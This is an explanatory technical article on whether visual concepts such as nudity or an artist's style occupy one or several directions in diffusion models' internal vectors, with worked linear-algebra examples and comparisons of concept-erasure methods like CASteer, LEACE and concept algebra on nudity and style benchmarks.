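# Do visual concepts in diffusion models occupy one direction or several?

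## What does it mean for a visual concept to have one dimension or several?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The network represents each word and each patch of the picture as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. To stop a model from drawing something, such as nudity, Van Gogh's style or a celebrity's face, researchers often look for the part of those vectors that carries the concept and remove it. They call this concept erasure.

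Researchers often assume that each concept lies along one direction in the space of vectors, so that deleting that direction deletes the concept. Others represent a concept with several directions or a curved surface. Distinguishing these claims requires some knowledge of where the vectors are in the model and a little linear algebra.

### From prompt to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore images, first shrinks each training image to a small grid of numbers called the latent. Training adds a random amount of noise to the latent, and another network, the denoiser, learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, the model starts with a latent of pure noise, then repeatedly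 predicts the noise and subtracts part of the prediction, often about 50 times. The autoencoder then converts the finished latent to pixels.

A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token. Together, these vectors are called the text embedding.

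The denoiser in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent grid through several layers and then enlarges it again. At several depths, it uses the text through cross-attention. Each position in the grid produces a query vector, and two learned matrices turn each token's embedding into a key vector and a value vector. The layer takes the dot product of the query with each key to get one score per token, and softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The position then receives the weighted sum of the values. For the prompt "red barn", a position with weights 0.2 and 0.8 receives 0.2 times the value of "red" plus 0.8 times the value of "barn". The full formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the number of entries in each key.

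Keys and values are linear functions of the text embedding, so a concept that occupies two directions in the embedding occupies at most two in a given layer's keys and at most two in its values. The softmax and most of the layers after it are nonlinear, so a straight line in the text embedding may become a curve in the image activations. A count of dimensions therefore applies only to one site, the place in the model where a researcher reads or changes the vectors. That site may be the text embedding, the cross-attention output, the denoiser's activations or its weights.

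At each denoising step, the model usually makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and multiplies the difference between them by a guidance scale. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual range of that scale as 0 to 20. Guidance makes the image match the prompt more closely, but it will also amplify a faint trace of a concept that an erasure method has left in the text.

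Later models changed the text vectors and how the image network uses them. SDXL (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) keeps the U-Net but enlarges it from 860 million to 2.6 billion parameters. It joins the outputs of two text encoders, so each token has 2,048 numbers instead of 768. FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, replaces the U-Net with a transformer, a stack of attention blocks. According to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), which reconstructed the details from the public code, a language model called T5 supplies one vector per token, CLIP supplies a single "pooled" vector for the whole prompt, and the transformer works with 3,072 numbers per token. The transformer has 19 blocks with separate weights for text and image, followed by 38 with shared weights, according to *DifFRACT* (2026). In every block, text and image tokens form one sequence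 and attend to each other.

Stable Diffusion 3, an earlier model with the same kind of two-way attention, was introduced in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. In that paper, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) explained the reason for the change. They argued that feeding a fixed text representation into the denoiser is not ideal, and let information flow from image to text as well. This complicates measuring a concept. The text embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 stays the same through all the denoising steps, whereas the text vectors in FLUX change from block to block and from step to step. In FLUX, the concept can also affect the image through the pooled vector, which adjusts the computation inside every block, as *SHIFT* (2026) describes.

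Most erasure methods were developed for U-Net models and do not carry over directly to transformer models such as FLUX. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports results for Unified Concept Editing, which rewrites cross-attention weights using a closed-form formula. The method cut the share of adversarial prompts that produced nudity from 95.8 to 6.3 percent in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only from 88.4 to 65.3 percent in FLUX with its default settings. Better settings might narrow that gap, but a finding about one model family is weak evidence about the other.

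### Directions, projection and rank

The algebra is the same for three numbers as for 768. Take the vector x = (2, 1, 2) and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. The dot product u·x multiplies matching entries and adds them up: 0.6×2 + 0.8×1 + 0×2 = 2. It measures how far x extends along u. To remove the direction, subtract that part:

x − u(u·x) = (2, 1, 2) − 2×(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 2).

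Projecting out u leaves a vector whose dot product with u is zero, so any later computation that depends only on the component along u receives zero. If u is a concept direction, meaning a vector that strengthens a concept in the image when added and weakens it when removed, this projection is the simplest form of erasure. A researcher can also build it into the model by replacing a weight matrix W with W − Wuuᵀ. The subtracted term, Wuuᵀ, depends on only one direction of the input, so this is the smallest kind of low-rank edit.

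Several directions span a subspace, which is the set of all sums of their multiples. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span a plane. A concept subspace is the span of all the directions that a concept uses at one site. To remove it, we take a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span it and do the same subtraction as before for each one.

The directions have to come from data, usually from paired prompts, which differ only in whether they mention the concept: "a street" and "a street in the style of Van Gogh". Subtracting the vector of the plain prompt from that of the other gives a difference vector. Suppose four such pairs give

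(3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0), (3, 0, 0.1) and (3, 0, −0.1).

Their average is (3, 0, 0), so the mean-difference direction, the usual estimate of a single concept direction, is (1, 0, 0). The rank of the set, which is the number of independent directions in it, is three. Rank alone is a poor guide to a concept's dimension, because in real data small incidental differences in wording nearly always raise the rank to its maximum.

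Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives a finer measure. It takes a matrix whose rows are the vectors and finds perpendicular directions, ordered by their share of the vectors' total squared length. For the four vectors above, the singular values are 6, 1.41 and 0.14. Their squares are 36, 2 and 0.02, or 94.7, 5.3 and 0.05 percent of the total. The effective rank is the number of directions needed to reach a chosen share of that total. Here it is one if the threshold is 90 percent and two if it is 95 percent.

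Whether the average is subtracted from the data before the decomposition matters even more. Principal component analysis, a close relative of SVD, does subtract it. In the example, this removes (1, 0, 0) from the count, and (0, 1, 0) then accounts for 99 percent of what remains. Two researchers with the same four pairs could therefore report main directions at right angles to each other, because one has described what the pairs share and the other how they differ.

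Removing the mean-difference direction from the four vectors leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0) and two much shorter vectors. These remainders average to zero, but none of them is zero. They may be residual concept content, meaning information that still lets the model draw the concept or a classifier detect it, or they may equally be differences between street scenes that have nothing to do with Van Gogh. Only generating images or training a classifier on the remainders can show which explanation is right.

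### Three counts under one word

A concept's "dimension" may mean different things in different papers. Much erasure work treats a concept, such as nudity, as either present or absent in an image, and its dimension is the number of directions that separate presence from absence. A second usage treats a concept as a set of alternative values, such as artistic style with its many artists, and counts the independent directions among the differences between those values. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui et al., 2023) derives limits on a concept's dimension in this second sense. A third usage counts the ways images can vary within a single value. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk et al., 2026) examines this variation for the prompt "An image of an elf", which can yield a Christmas helper or an immortal warrior.

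A toy model from the same paper shows how much the counts can differ. Skierś and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on pictures of a single triangle, square or circle, and controlled it with nine numbers. Three select the shape, and the other six set its red, green and blue values, its size, and its horizontal and vertical position. Squares in the training pictures vary only in colour, triangles in colour and size, and circles in all six properties.

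The concept "circle" has one, two or six dimensions in the same model, depending on what we count. One direction, the circle switch, separates circles from everything else. Two independent directions separate the three shapes, because the moves from triangle to square and from triangle to circle combine to give every other move between shapes. Circles vary among themselves along six directions, and squares along three.

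Reading a value can also take fewer directions than changing it. A sum of the three switches with weights 1, 2 and 3 identifies the shape, but no single direction leads from a triangle to both a square and a circle. So a classifier's success with one direction does not show that one direction is enough for control.

### Lines, planes, unions and curves

Concepts that occupy the same number of directions can also fill them differently. The table gives four arrangements in three-dimensional space and shows what happens to each when an erasure method removes the direction (1, 0, 0).

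| Arrangement | Vectors that express the concept | Free settings | Rank | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | (s, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Flat plane | (s, t, 0) | 2 | 2 | Everything that t controls |
| Union of two directions | (s, 0, 0) or (0, t, 0) | 1 at a time | 2 | All instances of the second kind, unchanged |
| Quarter circle | (cos θ, sin θ, 0), θ from 0° to 90° | 1 | 2 | Nothing at 0°, the full vector at 90° |

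The plane, the union and the quarter circle all have rank two, so rank cannot distinguish them. They differ in what lies between the known examples. On a plane, mixing two versions of the concept gives another version. In a union, the concept has separate forms, and a vector halfway between them may produce neither. On a quarter circle, changing one setting moves the concept along the curve, but no single direction follows it. The midpoint of the straight line between its ends, (0.5, 0.5, 0), has length 0.71, while every point on the arc has length 1. The path (t, t², t³) also has one free setting but has rank three, and similar paths exist in any number of dimensions. A set of difference vectors can therefore have high rank even when the concept varies in only one way.

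More than one subspace may also encode the same concept. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, used short biographies to study gender and profession in BERT, a language model. They measured retention, the accuracy with which a classifier recovers the concept from inside a subspace, and leakage, its accuracy when it uses only information outside the subspace. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and LEACE, a method designed for erasure, both found subspaces with the best possible retention. A classifier could recover almost nothing about either concept from outside the LEACE subspace, but it could still recover much of both from outside the logistic regression subspace. BERT evidently stores this information redundantly. If image models do the same, erasing a concept will require removing more directions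 than are needed to detect it, or different ones.

### Why the count matters for erasure

If a concept occupies several directions and an erasure method removes too few of them, the model can still produce the concept. In an example from *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025), the prompt "A painting of starry night." still produced a picture in Van Gogh's style after an erasure method had targeted "Van Gogh style". The style may have several directions, of which the method found only some. A simpler possible explanation is that the model associates the words "starry night" with the style, and the method never acted on those words. Examples like this show that an erasure was incomplete, but further measurements are needed to find out why.

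Removing too many directions damages retained concepts, which the erasure should leave unchanged. A vector that points in a random direction loses on average k/768 of its squared length when k of its 768 dimensions are deleted, which is 0.13 percent for one dimension and 6.5 percent for fifty. But real concepts are related to each other, and nudity shares directions with skin, bodies and perhaps oil painting. Because of this overlap, called entanglement, removing even one badly chosen direction can do substantial damage.

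Erasure papers evaluate their methods on generated images, using a few standard tests. One is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion. Schramowski and colleagues collected them under seven headings, such as violence and sexual content. Only 1.5 percent of the prompts contain toxic wording, so the set tests whether a concept still appears when the prompt doesn't name it. Studies of nudity, such as *ScaleErasure* (2026), generally use the 931 prompts labeled sexual.

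Most papers look for nudity in the resulting pictures with notai.tech's *NudeNet*, a detector that draws boxes around body parts and gives each a label and a confidence score. Papers use different confidence thresholds and count different body parts, so their nudity rates are rarely comparable. *TRCE* (2025) counts an exposed part at a confidence of 0.45 or higher, and *ScaleErasure* at 0.6 or higher. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) includes bare feet and armpits, while Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia.

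CLIP accuracy is the share of pictures that CLIP, used as a classifier, assigns to a given concept. It should fall for the erased concept and stay about the same for the retained ones. Grading Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the CLIP model that supplies its text encoder is somewhat circular, so Fuchi and Takagi chose other models.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two collections of images through the mean and spread of features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. A lower value means that the collections are more alike. *TRCE* compares the erased model's pictures with those of the original model, while *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) compares them with real photographs, so their FID values measure different things. FID can also differ from human judgment. Podell and colleagues found that users clearly preferred SDXL to earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, although its FID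 was no better. And because FID averages over thousands of everyday scenes, it can stay almost unchanged when an erasure ruins a concept similar to the target, such as the style of a second Post-Impressionist painter.

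## How many dimensions does theory predict?

Theory sets upper limits on how many dimensions a concept has but doesn't give the exact number. The most useful limits depend on how many values the concept can take. A yes-or-no concept needs at most one dimension, and a choice among ten artists needs at most nine. These limits hold only under conditions that an image generator may not meet.

### Concept algebra

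Wang and colleagues derived a limit of this kind from the score, a vector that points in a direction that makes a noisy image more probable given the prompt. For a prompt x and a noisy image y, the score is ∇ log p(y | x), where p is the probability density and ∇ is the gradient with respect to y. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the score has 16,384 entries, one for each number in the latent. The denoiser's noise prediction equals the score up to a factor that depends only on the denoising step, so researchers can compute the score from an existing model without further training. The site is therefore the denoiser's output.

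The derivation treats a prompt as a probability distribution over concept values. "A man" puts all the probability on one value of the concept sex, while "a person" divides it between two. Let Z be the concept to edit, such as sex, and W the other concepts in the prompt, such as profession. Wang and colleagues assume what they call causal separability: one part of the image depends only on Z, another only on W, and a remainder on neither, and an invertible function combines the parts. The probability of the image is then a product with a separate factor for each part. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the score is a sum as well:

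score = (part from Z) + (part from W) + (remainder).

If two prompts differ only in Z, their scores share the last two terms. Subtracting one score from the other leaves only the change in the Z part. The concept subspace is the span of all such differences.

If Z has L possible values, this subspace has at most L − 1 dimensions. The score of a prompt that doesn't specify Z is a weighted average of the scores for the individual values. Every difference between scores is therefore a linear combination of the L − 1 differences between the first value's score and each of the others.

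The limit is lower for a concept that combines independent attributes. Suppose a style consists of one of five palettes, one of four kinds of brushstroke and one of three textures. There are 60 styles, so the first limit is 59. But if each attribute affects its own part of the image, the subspace has at most 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 dimensions.

Both limits apply to one noisy image at one denoising step. The subspace may differ from one image to the next, so a concept that has one dimension for each noisy image could still occupy hundreds of directions across a large set of images. Many erasure methods need a single fixed direction that works for all images and steps, and concept algebra does not imply that one exists.

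Wang and colleagues estimate the subspace from spanning prompts, which vary the target concept and hold everything else constant. For sex, "a man" and "a woman" are enough. For style, they use 28 prompts of the form "a portrait of a mathematician in Art Deco style", which give up to 27 difference vectors. They then apply SVD and keep enough directions to explain a chosen share of the variation, so the number of dimensions depends partly on the share they choose.

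The edit replaces only the part of the score that lies in the subspace:

edited score = (I − P) × (original score) + P × (new score).

P is the projection onto the concept subspace, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If the concept direction is (1, 0, 0), the original score is (3, 1, 2) and the new prompt's score is (−3, 5, 0), then the edited score is (−3, 1, 2). The procedure re-estimates P at each denoising step.

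In experiments published in 2023, Wang and colleagues used concept algebra with Stable Diffusion to turn dogs into cats and to make smiling faces gloomy. They also tested 49 unlikely combinations of subject and style, such as a nuclear power plant as a Baroque painting. Ten raters compared the results with those of ordinary prompting and of concept composition, which adds the score for the style without projecting it. On average, the raters preferred concept algebra in 47.6 percent of cases, ordinary prompting in 16.2 percent and composition in 16.4 percent, and rejected all three in the rest. This suggests that confining the change to a subspace helps preserve the subject. But the test did not vary the number of directions, so it is weak evidence about dimension.

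Two smaller experiments reveal more about geometry. In one, Wang and colleagues set the sex component of a portrait to the average of the components for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", and the model drew androgynous figures. Points between the two values were therefore meaningful, as they would be on a straight line.

In the other, they tried to make a nurse male using a direction estimated from a buck and a doe. This failed, as they expected, because sex looks different in deer and in humans, which violates causal separability. Nudity could violate it too, since a nude looks quite different in a photograph than in an ink drawing. The difference vectors from many kinds of picture would then span several directions, even though "nude or not" is a yes-or-no concept.

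### Counting directions with linear probes

Another limit requires no assumption about how images arise. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a vector x by computing Wx + b, where the matrix W and the offset b are learned in training. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that all classes have the same mean vector if and only if no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess under any loss function that is convex in the probe's output. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex in this sense.

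The first half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that a probe's average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss at the class's mean. If all the class means are equal, the probe therefore can't do better than a constant guess. For the second half, Belrose and colleagues showed that if a constant guess minimizes cross-entropy, the class means must be equal.

To hide a label from linear probes, then, an edit has to make the class means equal. With two classes, projecting out the mean-difference direction is enough. With k classes, subtracting the overall mean from each class mean gives k vectors. Weighted by class size, these vectors add up to zero, so at most k − 1 of them are independent. Removing k − 1 directions is therefore always enough, and fewer are enough if the means lie on a line or in a smaller subspace.

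Suppose prompts for three artists are equally common and have the means in the second column of the table. The other columns show the means after projecting out different directions.

| Artist | Original mean | Without (1, 0, 0) | Without (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | Without (2, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | (3, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 1.2, 1) |
| Monet | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (1.2, 2.4, 1) |
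| Picasso | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

After removing (1, 0, 0), the direction from Picasso to Van Gogh, a linear probe can no longer distinguish those two artists from each other, but it can still distinguish Monet from both. Removing two directions, or k − 1 for k artists, makes all three indistinguishable to the probe.

The last column is for the label "Van Gogh or not". The other two artists have an average of (0, 1.5, 1), so the mean difference is (3, −1.5, 0), which points along (2, −1, 0). Removing that direction makes Van Gogh's mean equal the average of the other two, so no linear probe for this label can beat a constant guess. But Van Gogh's mean is now halfway between Monet's and Picasso's. If each artist's prompts cluster tightly around their mean, a nonlinear classifier can still pick out the middle cluster. A linear probe that chooses among all three artists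 can too, because it assigns a separate score to each.

Which directions are removed matters as much as how many. INLP, an older method, trains a probe, removes the directions the probe used, and repeats. Belrose and colleagues compared it with their own method, LEACE, on 18 parts of speech in BERT. LEACE removed 17 directions, while INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. An erasure method that removes directions one at a time until a detector finds nothing may similarly remove far more directions than erasing the concept requires.

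LEACE also minimizes the average squared change to the vectors. It first whitens the data, rescaling it to have equal variance in every direction, then finds the projection and reverses the rescaling. On short biographies, it removed binary gender from BERT's vectors by projecting out a single direction, and a classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) cautions that an AUROC above one half after LEACE does not prove that a second mean-difference direction remains. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, and it can exceed one half even when the two classes have the same mean. For example, suppose that four nude images score 1, 1, 1 and −3 on some linear measure and that all clothed images score 0. Both means are 0, but a nude image outranks a clothed one three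 times out of four, so the AUROC is 0.75.

### What several directions would mean

Suppose we remove the mean-difference direction for "nudity" at one site, and the model still draws nude figures until we remove four more directions. Linear detectability of the label "nude or not" can't explain this, because removing one well-chosen direction is enough to make the label linearly undetectable.

A single label may cover a varied concept. "Nude" covers different body parts, poses and media, and if a model treats these as separate values, each value after the first can need another direction. Removing the average difference between nude and clothed images leaves the differences among nude images largely intact, and these may be enough for the denoiser to draw a nude image.

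Later layers may also process the vectors nonlinearly, as the classifier in the Van Gogh example does, and the limits on a linear probe don't apply to them. Methods for erasing nonlinear information have had limited success. Belrose and colleagues note that an erasure designed against one family of nonlinear classifiers does not generalize well to others. They conjecture that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors is intractable in general.

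Finally, the prompts that recover the concept may differ from those used to find the direction. LEACE's guarantee covers the data it was fitted on. Naowarat and colleagues tested LEACE on HuBERT, a speech model, using separate recordings to find the subspace and to evaluate it. A probe could still recover substantial information about speech sounds from outside the subspace, even though both sets of recordings contained the same 39 sounds. The problem was worse for speaker identity, where each set had 40 speakers and none appeared in both. When they found and tested the subspace on the same speakers, containment was nearly optimal.

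They expect similar difficulty with facial identities, since any sample of faces leaves most people out. For nudity, the equivalent would be finding a direction with prompts that say "naked" and testing it with prompts that never use the word. Experiments would have to show what models can still generate after erasing that direction, but theory gives no reason to expect one direction to cover every kind of prompt.

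### A limit from the attention layers

The architecture of a model also limits how many directions a prompt can affect. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CleanVideo*, derived such a limit for video generators. An attention layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and each have their own queries, keys and values. If a head's output has 64 entries for each position, that output can span at most 64 directions. Liao and colleagues compare the model's activations for the target concept with those for an empty prompt, and allow each of the two 64 directions per head. Adding up the heads and layers gives a maximum rank of

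2 × heads × head dimension × layers.

In their example, one layer with 16 heads of dimension 64 gives 2 × 16 × 64 × 1 = 2,048.

This is an upper limit on what attention can transmit, and it is the same for every concept, including nudity, Van Gogh's style and the word "the". A concept could use anywhere from one to 2,048 directions. For a single layer, the factor of two is unnecessary. Both outputs of a head lie in the same 64-dimensional space, so their difference does too, and the limit is 1,024.

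The formula's limit is not restrictive in many transformers, because the heads together are as wide as the vectors they modify. For example, the first attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 have eight heads of dimension 40 and vectors of 320 numbers. The formula gives a limit of 640 dimensions for these layers, twice as many as the vectors have. The limit looks restrictive in Liao and colleagues' example because they compare 2,048 with a hidden dimension of more than 10,000.

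The derivation also assumes that text enters only through cross-attention, which is not true of FLUX, and it approximates the nonlinear parts of the network as linear around each point. Liao and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their method, not as a full description of such models. They put any nonlinear effects into an error term, whose size must be measured.

Their experiments provide better evidence for a small number of dimensions. CleanVideo adds trained modules to a video model, and each module can change the activations along only a few directions. Without the modules, 20.3 percent of CogVideoX-2B's videos contained detectable nudity. The rate fell to 13.5 percent with one direction per module, 7.7 with two, 4.2 with three and 1.7 with four. With five to nine directions, it varied between 1.9 and 3.6 percent, so using more than four brought no clear benefit.

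Four is far below 2,048, but it is a property of the intervention more than of the concept. Each module learns to replace nudity with clothing and adjusts its strength to the prompt, the position in the video and the denoising step. A fixed projection can't make these adjustments, so it might need more directions.

### Complete and exclusive representations

None of these limits is enough to determine whether a particular subspace is the right one. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) propose two criteria in *MAXBENCH*. A concept representation is complete if it contains all the information relevant to the concept, and exclusive if it contains no other information. They compare completeness to recall and exclusiveness to precision. The full activation space is complete but not at all exclusive, while a single direction may be exclusive but miss most of the concept.

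In Naowarat and colleagues' framework, retention and leakage test for something like completeness. Two other measures, purity and interference, concern a second concept. Purity is a probe's error rate when predicting the second concept from inside the subspace, so higher is better. Interference is the error rate on the second concept after the subspace is removed, so lower is better.

These measures can differ depending on which concept we remove. In BERT, removing the one-dimensional gender subspace did not make profession harder to predict. But removing the subspace LEACE found for 28 professions did make gender harder to predict, so the two overlap. A larger subspace has more room for such overlap.

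The speech experiments show the trade-off directly. Naowarat and colleagues estimated a speaker subspace from 1,172 people and increased its size from 40 dimensions to 700. Containment improved steadily, but purity fell as more information about speech sounds entered the subspace. No subspace size captured all the information about the speaker without including some about the sounds. For a concept like this, the number of dimensions depends on how much missing information and how much overlap a researcher will accept.

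Appapogu and colleagues tested only language models. They compared ten ways of representing six concepts, such as animals, countries and days of the week, in four models. To test a representation, they sampled points from it, moved the model's activations toward each point and checked whether the resulting text was about the concept and covered its full range. Affine subspaces, which are flat but need not pass through the origin, had better recall than single directions and steered more reliably. For ordered concepts such as days, curved representations were competitive with the best methods.

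Most of the advantage of affine subspaces came from the offset, the point around which the subspace is centred, rather than from the choice of directions. If the same is true of image models, a multi-dimensional method could outperform a single direction mainly because it has a better offset. A fair test of dimension would give both methods the same offset and change only the number of directions.

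## How much of a concept can a single direction control?

On a standard set of prompts, steering along one direction at each layer and denoising step removes about 96 percent of the exposed body parts that a detector finds in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images. This is the strongest evidence that a concept can be close to one-dimensional. But the vector can differ for each layer, step and token, so "one direction" can mean anything from a single vector to thousands.

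The idea began with the U-Net's bottleneck, the middle layer, where the image grid is smallest. In 2022, Mingi Kwon and colleagues described the activations there, known as h-space, as a nearly linear semantic space, in which adding a vector changes the image in an interpretable way. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) recount in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* that researchers developed these methods mainly to edit one given image at a time. Erasing a concept is harder because the same vectors have to work for every prompt.

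### From paired prompts to a steering vector

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu et al., 2025) steers the output of cross-attention, through which the prompt affects the image. For nudity, it combines 15 subjects with 14 contexts to get 210 pairs of prompts, such as "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity". The model generates an image for each prompt, with the same starting noise for both members of a pair. At every cross-attention layer and denoising step, the method records the vector that the layer produces for each image patch, then averages these vectors over all patches and prompts, separately for prompts with and without nudity. It subtracts the average without nudity from the average with nudity and scales the result to length 1 to get the mean-difference direction, f.

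When the model later generates a new image, the method changes each patch's vector c to

c' = c − β max(f·c, 0) f.

The dot product f·c estimates how much of the concept the patch contains, and β sets how strong the change is. Taking the maximum, which Gaintseva and colleagues call clipping, leaves a patch unchanged if its dot product is negative.

Suppose the average outputs are (4, 5, 2) with nudity and (1, 1, 2) without it. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so f = (0.6, 0.8, 0). For a patch with c = (2, 1, 2), the dot product is 2. With β = 1, the formula is an ordinary projection and gives (0.8, −0.6, 2). With β = 2, the default, it is

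(2, 1, 2) − 2×2×(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−0.4, −2.2, 2).

This reflection changes the component along f from 2 to −2 and leaves the perpendicular component and the vector's length of 3 unchanged.

A patch with the vector (−1, 0, 2) has a dot product of −0.6 with f, so clipping leaves it unchanged. Without clipping, the reflection would change the dot product to +0.6, adding nudity to a patch that had none.

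How well an erasure works depends on the amount subtracted. Gaintseva and colleagues tested this by erasing the cartoon dog Snoopy and measuring the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. The unedited model scored 78.5. Subtracting f with a constant weight of 2 lowered the score only to 72.8, while the formula above lowered it to 48.5. The constant weight also changed pictures of Mickey Mouse more than the formula did. Both versions used the same directions, so an erasure can fail even when its direction is good.

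The directions also don't depend much on the exact prompts. Gaintseva and colleagues estimated them from three separate sets of prompts and got similar results, and using more than 50 prompt pairs made little difference.

### What CASteer removes

In *RASteer*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared CASteer, a baseline for their own method, with several other methods on I2P. Their method adjusts the direction to protect retained concepts. The others include Unified Concept Editing (UCE), RECE and MACE, which all edit the model's weights. RECE repeats an edit like UCE's on text embeddings that still produce the concept, and MACE combines a closed-form edit with trained low-rank changes. The table shows how many exposed body parts NudeNet detected in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

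| Method | Female breasts | Male genitalia | Belly, feet and armpits | Other parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 182 | 7 | 326 | 97 | 612 |
| UCE | 45 | 1 | 67 | 17 | 130 |
| MACE | 16 | 5 | 72 | 7 | 100 |
| RECE | 5 | 9 | 61 | 8 | 83 |
| CASteer | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

CASteer has by far the lowest total, but most of its lead comes from fewer detections of bellies, feet and armpits. Without those categories, the unedited model has 286 detections, UCE 63, MACE 28, RECE 22 and CASteer 18. One direction per layer and step therefore removes explicit nudity about as well as the best of these weight edits. It also removes much more bare skin, which may not be an advantage for users who want to keep images such as people in sandals.

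Detections of male genitalia rose from 7 to 8. This could mean that male nudity needs its own direction, but the numbers are tiny, and Gaintseva and colleagues found a drop from 10 to 1 in their own test. In total, they counted 646 detections before CASteer and 7 after. Such counts vary a lot between papers. For example, SAeUron, a method based on learned features, has 18 detections in one paper and 372 in the other. But CASteer removes at least 96 percent of detections in both papers.

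This success extends to prompts quite unlike those used to find the directions. Every positive prompt in CASteer's pairs contains the word "nudity", but a search reported in *SHIFT* found it in only one of the I2P prompts. A wider search for 133 related words and phrases found only 72 prompts that mention nudity.

*SHIFT* applies a similar method to FLUX.1. In the [dev] version, nudity detections fell by 90 percent (from about 61 to 6) for prompts that mention nudity and by 73 percent (from about 544 to 146) for the rest. A direction for Snoopy also worked on descriptions that avoid the name. For "Schulz's beagle character", the CLIP score for Snoopy fell from 22.4 to 14.2, about as low as for prompts that used the name. One direction can evidently cover many ways of asking for a concept, although it works less well when the prompt doesn't mention the concept.

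CASteer's results are weaker evidence that the direction contains the whole concept. In SDXL, Gaintseva and colleagues counted 282 detections of nudity without steering, 86 with β = 1 and 27 with β = 2, all without clipping. In SANA, a transformer model, the counts were 91, 20 and 9. If nudity lay entirely along f in the cross-attention output, setting β to 1 would remove all the nudity that comes from the prompt, and a reflection (β = 2) would remove no more. A reflection can push the image far enough towards clothing to outweigh signs of nudity that f doesn't capture.

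Most of the detections that remained in SDXL at β = 1 were mild. Bellies, feet and armpits accounted for 68 of the 86, and detections of female breasts had fallen from 85 to 12. So a single projection at each layer removes most explicit nudity, and the reflection removes most of the rest.

### How many vectors make one direction?

CASteer uses a separate vector for each layer and denoising step. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, so with 50 steps one concept has 800 vectors. We can't count all 800 towards one dimension, because different layers represent the image in different spaces. But the 50 vectors within a layer share a space and could span up to 50 dimensions.

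Other methods share their vectors in different ways:

| Method | Site | A separate vector for | The same vector for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASteer in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Cross-attention output | Each layer and step | All image patches |
| CASteer in SDXL | Cross-attention output | Each layer | All patches and steps |
| *SHIFT* | Text vectors in FLUX.1 | Each block and token position | All steps |
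| Wang, Belkin and Wang | Activations of one U-Net block | Each image position | All steps that they steer |

A separate vector for each step seems unnecessary. For SDXL, Gaintseva and colleagues took their vectors from SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of the model that can generate an image in one step. They used the same vector at all 30 steps of the full model, which gave the reduction from 282 detections to 27.

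*SHIFT* tests this more directly in FLUX.1 [schnell], which takes four steps. The method subtracts a multiple of the steering vector from each text token's vector, then restores the token vector's original length. The multiple depends on how similar the prompt is to the concept's name and, in the standard version, on a linear classifier that detects the concept in the activations. Steering away from Snoopy with the first step's vectors at all four steps lowered the CLIP score from 28.0 to 18.7, and using different vectors for each step gave the same score.

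However, the vectors change direction between steps. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Relative to the first step's vectors, it falls as low as 0.26 by the second step for some blocks and concepts, and is lowest at the third or fourth. This has little effect on the image because the text matters much less by then. Steering only the first two steps gave a score of 18.8, almost the full effect, while steering only the last two gave 26.5. A concept may therefore occupy several directions over the whole process and still be controllable with only one.

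The same vectors also work in FLUX.1 [dev], which takes 28 steps. Out of 605 detections of nudity, 152 remained after steering with [dev]'s own vectors and 156 after steering with vectors from [schnell]. The average cosine similarity between the two models' nudity directions is 0.71, an angle of about 45 degrees. Two quite different directions thus worked almost equally well in the same model, so a successful erasure doesn't identify a unique direction. We would expect this result if nudity filled a subspace that both directions partly cover, but it could also happen if nudity had one true direction and both estimates contained some of it.

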